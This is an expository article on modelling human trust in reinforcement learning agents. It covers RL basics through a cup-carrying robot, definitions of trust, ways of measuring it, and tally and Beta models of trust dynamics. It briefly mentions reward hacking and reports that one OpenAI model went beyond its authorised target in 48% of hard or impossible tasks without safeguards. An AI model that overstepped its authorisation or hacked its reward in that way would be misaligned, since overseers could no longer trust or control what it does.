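# Modelling Human Trust in Reinforcement Learning Agents

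## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to trust one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called reward. People work alongside these agents and take advice from them, and how much they trust an agent affects what they let it do. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have built mathematical models of that trust. A typical model estimates how much a person trusts an agent at a given moment and how the agent's next success or failure will change that trust. Designers can use it to predict when someone will hand over a task, or to correct trust that is too high or too low. Much of the work began with autopilots, factory controllers and robots that did not learn, so the kind of machine people were dealing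 with matters when interpreting each result.

### How reinforcement learning works

For example, a household robot might carry cups from the living room to the kitchen over a floor of square tiles. The robot's current tile is the state, and a move to a neighbouring tile is an action. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for reaching the kitchen with the cup, and loses 20 if it breaks the cup, which ends the trip. These points are the reward. The long route to the kitchen takes six moves over dry floor. The short route takes two, but the tile in between is wet, and the robot slips there and drops the cup one time in ten.

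A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the total reward from some moment on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot's trips are short and always end, so γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts there and follows that policy. From the living room, the long route is worth 10 − 6 = 4. On the short route, a safe crossing brings 8 and a slip brings −21, so the expected return is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−21) = 5.1. A robot that learns well from these rewards will take the short route across the wet tile and break one cup in ten.

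The robot starts without any of these figures and has to estimate them, for example by averaging the returns that followed each choice. If it slips on its first crossing, its estimate for the short route is −21. If it then always took the route that looked best, it would never cross again and so never correct the estimate. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse to find out more. Anyone watching during this phase sees behaviour quite unlike what the robot will settle on.

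The formal framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write as a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ) of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. If the floor were wet on some days and the robot's camera could not detect it, part of the state would be hidden, and the model would be a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A person's trust is similarly hidden from a robot, which is why trust models often use POMDPs.

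Language models now fit the same description. Yang and colleagues call reinforcement learning central to the models' post-training, the stage after they learn to predict text, and date its first use at scale to InstructGPT in 2022. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score, based for example on whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) extends this description to models that plan, use tools and keep a memory over many steps. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the advances behind the model of that name.

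### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much later work builds, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Trust is needed only when there is both uncertainty and something to lose. For example, the owner of a robot that carries cups would have no need to trust it if it never slipped or if the cups were paper.

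Other definitions put trust closer to action. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust within organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See prefer a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance, what a person actually does with the machine, as behaviour. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so a definition that merged trust with reliance would hide their influence. Trustworthiness is outside the chain because it is a property of the machine, namely how well it serves the person's goals, whatever the person believes.

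Suppose the robot's owner thinks it breaks one cup in a hundred, when it actually breaks one in ten. She still lets it carry only two of every ten cups, because loading it takes longer than walking to the kitchen herself. Her trust is high, the robot's trustworthiness is lower than she believes, and her reliance is low. Someone who looked only at her reliance might conclude that she distrusts the robot and try to reassure her, even though she already overestimates how reliable it is.

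Lee and See mention the same gap among operators who trust their automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. They criticise studies, some with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that measure trust by the share of suggestions a programmer accepts, a share that deadlines alone can raise.

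Overtrust is trust above what the agent's trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Trust that matches the agent's trustworthiness is calibrated. In one of Lee and See's examples of overtrust, the pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of undertrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse and undertrust to disuse, though these links do not always hold, since the cup robot's owner overtrusts a machine she hardly uses.

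Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word here. On one view, trusting differs from merely relying because the person who trusts can be betrayed, and a machine without consciousness cannot betray anyone. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted theories of trust to fit machines. Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute because it requires only an attitude about expected help in a risky situation, and people clearly hold such attitudes towards machines.

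### Why a learned policy is harder to trust

Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into three types: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Drawing on research on personal relationships, they add that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. A learned policy causes difficulties with all three types of information.

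Process is the first basis for trust to weaken, because nobody wrote the rules the robot follows. If an engineer had scripted the cup robot, its program would contain a line about wet tiles, and the engineer could explain it. The learned robot crosses the wet tile because its estimate for that route, about 5.1, is higher than its estimate for the other. In a room of a few dozen tiles, an expert can find both estimates in a table. For larger problems, a neural network usually replaces the table, and the preference is spread over many weights that nobody can read as a rule.

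Purpose is also less certain, because the reward may not match what the user wants. The cup robot's designers set the penalty for a broken cup at 20 points. The short route has the higher expected return when the penalty is below 31 points, and the long route does when it is above 31. An owner whose cups are heirlooms would want a robot that takes the long route, but she could easily see several safe deliveries before a cup broke and she learned that hers takes the short one. Yang and colleagues discuss a more serious form of the problem, reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward through a shortcut that the designers never intended.

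People seem to trust an agent more when it serves their priorities. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants worked with three versions of an agent that made recommendations, which *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes in a search task. All three planned from a model of the task, so none learned by trial and error. The first assumed that the person shared its reward weights, the numbers that set how much each goal counts. The second estimated the person's weights but kept optimising its own, and the third optimised the person's. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42, 0.45 and 0.65 respectively. Estimating someone's priorities made little difference unless the agent also acted on them. Task performance did not differ significantly between the versions, so better results are unlikely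 to explain the extra trust. People may simply trust an agent more when it recommends what they would have done anyway.

Performance, the remaining heading, covers only the situations that have already come up. A robot that has learned on bare tiles may do something odd on a rug. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it normally has, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. A user who had only given it tasks it could finish would have had little reason to expect that. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond the target in none. The two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the test cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the change. It does show how much behaviour can change between versions, and an update could also make it worse.

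Some agents also keep learning while people use them. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021) compared two reinforcement learning agents that learned to predict a hazard during the session. The only participant, a member of the research team, tried a wider range of strategies with the agent that became useful sooner, although the other could reach greater accuracy. The pilot did not measure trust directly, but it raises the possibility that people form their view of a learning agent when it performs worst.

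Scripted machines cannot be assumed safe, as the autopilot and the Royal Majesty show. A learned policy also does not change from day to day if its developers freeze it before release.

### Four meanings of "computational trust"

Anyone searching for models of trust in machines will soon find the phrase "computational trust", which has at least four meanings. In computer security, it refers to authentication, such as using cryptographic certificates to verify the identity of a machine or user. In research on software agents and online markets, it refers to reputation scores, which a program calculates from its own dealings with, say, a seller and from other buyers' reports. Neither of these meanings requires a model of anyone's attitude towards a machine.

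Roboticists use the phrase for two other things. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers, selected from 1,916 search results from 2013 to 2023, and divides their models into artificial trust and natural trust. Artificial trust is a machine's assessment of how trustworthy someone else is. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helping to lay a table learns that its partner often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes and leaves the cutlery to the person. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) divides this kind of trust into a belief about the person's competence and a belief about their willingness.

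Models of artificial trust, in which a machine does the trusting, can look confusingly like models of human trust. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses a POMDP in which the hidden quantity is an adviser's quality, expressed as a coefficient. An adviser with a coefficient of 0 suggests actions at random. With a coefficient of 1, an adviser choosing among three actions worth 5, 4 and 3 names the best one about two times in three. The agent infers the coefficient from the advice it receives and weighs later advice accordingly. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to trust its partner in the trust game, an economic experiment in which one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return some.

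Natural trust is the machine's estimate of how much a person trusts it. Models of human trust in reinforcement learning agents fall into this category. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) divides such work into inferring a person's trust, using the estimate to change the robot's behaviour, calibrating trust and repairing it. It also criticises most such models for reducing trust to reliability in simplified tasks. In Lee and See's terms, these models cover performance but leave out process and purpose, which is especially unfortunate for learned policies.

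### Two roles for reinforcement learning

A study of trust can involve reinforcement learning in two ways. Reinforcement learning may have trained the agent that people are supposed to trust, or an agent may use it to learn how to respond to trust, with some estimate of trust included in its state or reward. These roles are independent, so a robot with fully scripted movements could still learn from reward when its partner trusts it enough to accept an offer of help.

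Both roles appear together in a simulation by Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?* A humanitarian organisation uses reinforcement learning to decide how to share out a resource such as solar panels or cook stoves. Each member of the community has a level of trust in the organisation, τ, between 0 and 1, and accepts a service with probability τ. After each round, trust changes in two steps:

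influence = λu + (1 − λ) × fairness

new τ = δ × influence + (1 − δ)τ

Here u is the average quality of the services the member has received. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated across the member and their neighbours. The weights λ and δ set how much personal benefit counts relative to fairness, and how much recent experience counts relative to existing trust. With both weights at 0.5, an average service quality of 0.4 and a fairness score of 0.6 would lower a member's trust from 0.8 to 0.65.

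Balepur and colleagues compared a learner that ignored trust, one that knew everyone's starting trust and one that had to estimate it. The learner that estimated trust improved fairness and the community's trust the most, but made the organisation itself somewhat less successful. They suspect that its estimates were conservative and that this led to fairer policies. The study didn't involve a real community. Its model also makes acceptance depend on trust alone, so it can't represent someone like the cup robot's owner, who trusts the robot but carries the cups herself.

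An agent can also take trust into account without learning by trial and error. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, address the problem that a robot that maximises task reward often loses its partner's trust, while one that maximises trust does the task less well. They add a trust bonus to the robot's reward, in a form that limits the loss in task performance. They then use a model of how experience changes trust to compute the robot's policy directly, by linear programming. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, the robot gained trust with minimal loss in task performance. The table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also planned its actions from a model, with its partner's trust as the hidden part of the state. Rewards, policies and Markov decision processes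 therefore appear in many trust studies whose robot never learned by trial and error.

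## How trust in an agent is measured

A robot that plans around its partner's trust needs a numerical measure of that trust, as does anyone fitting or testing a trust model. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, observing their behaviour or recording physiological signals. The choice of measure determines what a fitted model predicts, such as people's questionnaire answers or their interventions.

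### Questionnaires

If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, asking is the most direct method. It is also the most common one in studies of robots, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), because questionnaires cost little and people can fill them in repeatedly. (Usability and team fluency have questionnaires of their own, and understanding has its own tests.)

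One popular questionnaire comes from Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation. The version in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* has four questions:

- How predictable is the robot's behaviour from one moment to the next?
- How far can you count on the robot to do its job?
- How much faith do you have that it will cope with similar situations later?
- How much do you trust it overall?

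To collect data for their model, the researchers showed people videos of a robot clearing a table, in a preset or random order. Participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7 before the first action and after every action, and the researchers averaged the answers. This average can hide differences between the answers. For example, if a robot drops every glass, a person might give it 7 for predictability and 1 on the other three questions. Her average would be 2.5, even though she trusts the robot as little as the scale allows.

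Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a longer scale in 2000, which is now the most widely used in research on AI. Five of its 12 items express distrust and seven express trust, for example confidence in the system. People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found trust and distrust so strongly opposed that they treated the two as ends of one continuum. Researchers who follow them reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 items. Others report separate scores for trust and distrust. Many researchers also replace "the system" with "the AI", usually without checking that the scale still works.

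Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran that check with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two staged videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system performed well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky. On the seven trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.53 and the bad one 1.78, while the good car averaged 4.13 and the bad one 1.86.

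The scale could therefore distinguish good systems from bad ones, but the answers did not fit a single range from distrust to trust. The comparative fit index, which measures how well a proposed structure matches the data, was 0.887, below the 0.95 that researchers usually want. A structure with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better. The two scores had a correlation of about −0.7 with each other, and positive emotion had a correlation of about 0.4 with trust but only about −0.15 with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report both scores and never to average all 12 items.

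Some of the split may come from wording, since people often answer negatively phrased items differently whatever the subject. The two-factor structure is also not very stable. In one version of the analysis, with two weak items removed, it fitted well for only one of the four videos. The study also tested an eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues wrote for AI. Its items supported a single trust score across all four videos, but the scale cannot measure distrust separately. The participants only watched and had nothing at stake. A learned policy that fails one time in ten would be a harder test for either scale than a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong.

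### What people do with the machine

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes counting how often a person takes over from the robot and recording which tasks the person hands to it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) adds the time people spend monitoring the robot. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot's autonomous mode less reliable for part of a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as when and how often they switched modes. However, participants' trust was linked more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so a change in trust does not necessarily mean that they had noticed a change in the robot.

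When an agent gives advice, researchers usually measure trust by compliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes studies that calculate compliance as the share of a person's decisions that match the agent's recommendation. That share includes decisions the person would have made anyway. Suppose someone's final answer matches the agent's in 80 of 100 cases, but she had already chosen the same answer in 70 of them before seeing the advice. She switched to the agent's answer in 10 of the 30 cases where she had initially disagreed, so her agreement rate is 80% and her switching rate is 33%.

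Behaviour also depends on how much people stand to lose if the robot fails. The owner of the cup robot trusted it but hardly used it, and someone could just as easily distrust a robot but use it often. In the table-clearing task, the team earned points when the robot moved an object successfully and could lose points when it failed. If the person moved the object instead, the team got nothing. The last column shows the expected points from letting the robot try, for someone who thinks it has an even chance of success.

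| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Expected points at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | −3 |

This person should let the robot move the bottle but stop it from moving the can or the glass, even though her opinion of the robot does not change. Anyone who thinks the robot has any chance of success should let it try a bottle, because dropping one loses no points. An observer who saw only the bottles might therefore wrongly conclude that she trusts it. For the glass, the expected score is 3b − 9(1 − b), where b is the believed chance of success, and this is positive only when b is above 75%. The participants behaved roughly this way, letting the robot move bottles even when their trust was low and tending to stop it from moving the glass unless their trust was high.

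The glass is the more informative object, but it still provides only a yes-or-no measure of trust. Someone who gives the robot an 80% chance of success and someone who gives it a 99% chance would both let it proceed.

A choice is even weaker evidence of trust when the person sees no alternative. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report on experiments with more than 2,168 people, in which a robot offered guidance during an emergency. They warn that an observer may mistake a decision for trust when the person had no other option. Social pressure can have a similar effect. They count a decision as trusting only if the person puts something at risk and recognises an alternative. The trust game meets both conditions, because the investor could lose the money and is free to keep it. Even so, the amount invested depends partly on how much the investor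 dislikes risk, which Wagner and colleagues represent as a separate quantity.

### Signals from the body

Physiological sensors could in principle track a person's trust continuously, even between decisions, without asking questions. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, tried this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and with skin conductance, which reflects arousal. Their 45 participants imagined driving a car with a simulated obstacle sensor. In each trial, the obstacle sensor reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant chose to trust or distrust the report, and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The reports were always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

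The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows and calculated 149 features for each, such as the average frequency at one electrode. They then trained a separate classifier for each person to label each window "trust" or "distrust". When all the classifiers used the same 12 features, average accuracy was 71%. When the researchers chose features separately for each person, the average rose to 79%, and individual results ranged from 62% to 100%. Either way, a new user would first have to complete a set of labelled trials to train their classifier.

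These figures may be too high. The researchers labelled every window from the reliable block "trust" and every window from the faulty block "distrust", whatever the participant had chosen. The labels have some support, because several hundred online participants had, on average, trusted the reliable sensor and distrusted the faulty one. But a faulty sensor may also be annoying or tiring to deal with, and skin conductance responds to stress and mental effort too. Neighbouring windows also overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so some of the signal used to test the classifier had also been used to train it.

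The procedure would also be hard to follow while working alongside a robot. Participants wore a nine-channel headset with conductive cream on the electrodes, completed a nine-minute baseline task and kept their hands still on a desk.

Cameras and microphones are less intrusive. In *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, Alzahrani (2025) found that heart rate and skin temperature differed between trust and distrust, and also used blinking, pitch, speech rate and facial expression as indicators. Eye movements are another possible indicator. Alzahrani's classifiers separated decisions to trust the robot from decisions to distrust it. But if people accept a robot's help because failure has no consequences, a classifier trained on those decisions will learn to label their facial expressions as signs of trust.

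### One rating or many

Many studies ask about trust only once, at the end, and can miss how it changes during the task. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016), 15 people labelled passages of an interview transcript with an assistant that learned from their corrections, though not by reinforcement learning. Only some saw explanations of the assistant's choices, but all rated their trust at intervals during the task. With explanations, trust typically rose until the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level, while without them it declined. The final ratings alone would have suggested that explanations made no difference. With 15 people the two patterns are only suggestive, but a single rating can clearly mislead if it is taken at the wrong moment, especially when the agent is still changing.

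A common summary of repeated ratings is the area under the trust curve. The researcher plots trust against time and measures the area beneath the line. Dividing by the length of the session, T, gives the average:

average trust = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ trust(t) dt

When the ratings are evenly spaced, this measure is roughly their mean. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes a version that needs only one of two answers each time, such as "trust" or "distrust". Suppose two owners of the cup robot rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each of five trips. One answers 6 after each of the first four trips, then 3 after the fifth, when a cup breaks. The other answers 3 every time. Both finish on 3, but the first owner's average is 5.4 and the second's is 3.

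Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, concluded that the average area captures trust over a whole interaction better than a rating at the end. This is partly true by definition, since they set out to measure trust across the entire experience. The average can be worse than the final rating for predicting what someone will do next. An owner who answers 3, 6, 6, 6 and 6 also averages 5.4, but is probably readier to send the robot out again than the owner who has just swept up a cup. Models of trust dynamics therefore need the whole sequence of ratings.

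Researchers can measure trust quickly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid whose reliability the experimenters had fixed. The laboratory group completed 40 trials in about nine minutes, so the experimenters could measure trust roughly every 13 seconds. The group answered Muir's and Jian's questionnaires only once, at the end.

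In longer or busier tasks, researchers have to compromise between collecting trust ratings regularly and leaving the work uninterrupted. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same while they attended to other tasks, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds went by without a report. The pauses guarantee regular data but interrupt the work. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) let people move a slider from 0 to 100 whenever they liked. Trust rose by an average of 16 points per rating with a robot that always put items in the right place, and fell by 15 with one that misplaced half of them. Most ratings came at the last of the four grasps in a trial, apparently because people wanted to see more before they judged. This makes an untouched slider hard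 to interpret, because the person's trust may be steady or they may still be deciding.

### Whether one number is enough

Most of these methods produce a single score, but there is a good case that trust has several parts. People trust the same machine in some respects and not in others. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. Her trust and distrust are both high and both justified. A single score would place her in the middle of the scale, beside someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. One of Holliday and colleagues' participants accepted that the assistant would make mistakes but objected that "I don't know how it's doing it", a complaint that more accurate labels would not have addressed.

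Modellers can reply that their number serves a narrower purpose. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses trust to summarise the whole history of the interaction, which is too long for a robot to plan with. The number is good enough if it predicts whether the person will step in. When the researchers later tested the planning robot, it used its model's estimate of trust and not the questionnaire scores, which the researchers kept as a check.

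If this reply is right, the dispute can be tested by checking whether people with the same trust score act alike. Suppose two people have the same score, but one doubts that the robot can hold a glass and the other suspects that it prioritises speed over keeping glasses intact. A successful delivery should reassure the first more than the second. A single score would then predict the behaviour of at least one of them badly, and a model with several trust dimensions might do better.

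The evidence for measuring trust as a single number is modest so far. A model of people's interventions fitted the data slightly better when it included trust than when it left trust out, with log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4 (closer to zero is better), but it also had more adjustable parameters. Both fits were fairly poor, which the researchers attribute to large differences between people. They accept that a measure with several dimensions might be more accurate.

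## Trust modelled as a tally of successes and failures

The simplest way to model a changing trust score is to raise it when the machine succeeds and lower it when the machine fails. Such a model needs no sensors and few questions for the user, because it relies mainly on the record of the machine's performance. Researchers have developed these models on machines that did not learn by reinforcement. Most were simulated aids whose error rates the experimenters chose, and one was a robot arm that had learned by imitation.

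### A juice plant with faulty pumps

This line of work began in the early 1990s with Moray and Lee. Their participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, with two pumps and a heater that could each be run automatically or manually. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

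Lee and Moray first predicted trust from the current trial alone, using the plant's efficiency and the presence of a fault. But people do not forget a fault when the next trial begins. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of faults spread over several trials. The time-series model therefore includes the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as:

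T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is performance (the plant's output divided by its input), F records a fault and a is random noise. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how much performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much of the previous trial carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.7 and a fault has pushed trust 3 points below its usual level. If we ignore the other terms, the gap shrinks to 2.1 points after one trial, 1.5 after two and 1.0 after three.

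Lee also used a time-series model to predict operators' use of the three automatic controllers. Operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the trust equation adds its terms without justification. They also doubt that it would transfer easily to other tasks, since each would need its own definitions of performance and fault. Another drawback of the linear form is that a fault always subtracts the same amount of trust, however long the person has used the machine. Several faults in a row can also push predicted trust below the scale's minimum.

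### Three regularities

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) required a better model to reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments. A person's trust depends on what it was a moment before. Failures usually change it more than successes do. Trust also stabilises as the person gains experience with the same machine.

In the memory experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, which had 75 participants, correct advice about the images raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on the circumstances, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. People in the juice plant had met only two faults, which may have had a large effect because they were rare. The memory aid gave wrong advice in up to 12 of 40 trials, and failures still affected trust more than successes did.

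The same figures suggest why trust has to level off. If every success added 1.5 points and every failure subtracted 4, trust in an aid that was right 90% of the time would rise by 38 points every 40 trials. Even from zero, it would pass the top of the scale after just over 100 trials, so the steps must get smaller somehow.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang represent trust after each task as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Good experience adds to α and bad experience adds to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

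predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds ws to α, and each failure adds wf to β. The model therefore has four parameters for each person: the gains ws and wf, and the starting values α₀ and β₀, which represent the person's earlier experience with automation in general.

Suppose the owner of the cup robot starts with α₀ = 100 and β₀ = 50, and her gains are 20 for a success and 50 for a failure.

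| | α | β | Trust | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 100 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.500 |
| After 40 trips with 4 broken cups | 820 | 250 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.732 |

A broken cup on the first trip costs 0.167. After 40 trips, it costs 0.034. A little algebra gives the size of each step:

rise after a success = (1 − trust) × ws / (α + β + ws)

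fall after a failure = trust × wf / (α + β + wf)

The sum α + β grows with every task, so trust changes less each time and settles. The drop in trust after a failure is also proportional to current trust. This fits the table-clearing experiment in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where people with more trust appeared to lose more of it after a failure and gain less after a success.

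These formulas cast some doubt on the usual reading of the second regularity. Even with equal gains, a failure moves trust further than a success whenever trust is above 0.5, because trust is then further from 0 than from 1. At a trust of 0.7, with gains that are small compared with α + β, a failure lowers trust about 2.3 times as much as a success raises it. In the memory experiment, this ratio was 2.6 among trials in which people were wrong both before and after the advice, and 3.1 among trials in which they were right both times. Average trust at the end of that experiment was between 57 and 82, depending on the aid's reliability. Much of the apparent bias against failure could therefore arise in someone who counts successes and failures equally.

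To fit the model to a new person, Guo and Yang first find the four numbers that best explain each earlier user's ratings. The spread of those numbers forms a prior, a statement of which values are common before anyone has heard from the new person. She then rates her trust after each of a few training tasks, and the fitting procedure chooses the values that maximise

Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(α₀, β₀, ws, wf)

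where tᵢ is her rating after task i and P is the prior. The sum rewards values that make her ratings probable, and the last term penalises values that were rare among earlier users. Each new rating triggers another fit.

Only the ratios between the four numbers affect predicted trust. Multiplying all of them by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the distribution narrower, so their absolute size describes how closely a person's ratings follow the curve.

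### The test with simulated drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from the drone experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, which introduced the area measure of trust. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, but each task had its own display and only one could be open at a time. Automatic alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, could save them from switching. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

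Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. The model received the new user's first 10 ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between prediction and rating, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's model, OPTIMo. OPTIMo was at a disadvantage because it normally also infers trust from people's interventions, which Guo and Yang left out.

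More frequent ratings reduced the error more than longer training did. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the training from 5 trials to 40 reduced it only from 0.076 to 0.068. A harder test would compare the model with a baseline that repeats each person's last rating, which should do well for anyone whose trust has stopped changing.

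The average error hides large differences between people. Guo and Yang grouped the participants by prediction error and average trust, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that followed the machine's performance and then settled, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout. The label "Bayesian decision maker" depends on how well the model fits a person, not on whether that person's trust is reasonable.

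Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same types when a robot made a sequence of recommendations and a reward-based measure stood in for success. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found them again among 130 people with a poorer threat detector, which was right in only 62% to 70% of trials. The average fitted values were:

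| Type | People | α₀ | β₀ | ws | wf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In the largest group, a success had a slightly higher gain than a failure, whereas Guo and Yang had found the opposite for most of their participants. At this group's starting trust of 0.64, a failure would still change trust about one and a half times as much as a success. It is therefore safer to say that failures change trust more than successes do than to say that they have higher gains.

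The model fails for oscillators. For someone with their average values, it predicts trust of about 0.52 from the first trial to the last and treats every swing as noise. Its errors can be used to identify such people, but it can't explain why their trust swings. Bhat and colleagues found that oscillators were significantly more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, which may be part of the explanation.

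Disbelievers also checked the images themselves more often, in 78% of trials against 51% for the Bayesian group. They did not detect threats significantly better and did worse on the steering task, so they averaged 963 points out of 1,500, against 1,082 for the Bayesian group. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from personality and expectations with 70% accuracy. Calling everyone Bayesian would also be right for 70% of the sample, though it would never identify a disbeliever.

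### Where trust settles

If a machine succeeds with a constant probability r, then after n tasks α is about α₀ + n·r·ws and β is about β₀ + n·(1 − r)·wf. As n grows, the starting values stop mattering and predicted trust approaches

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

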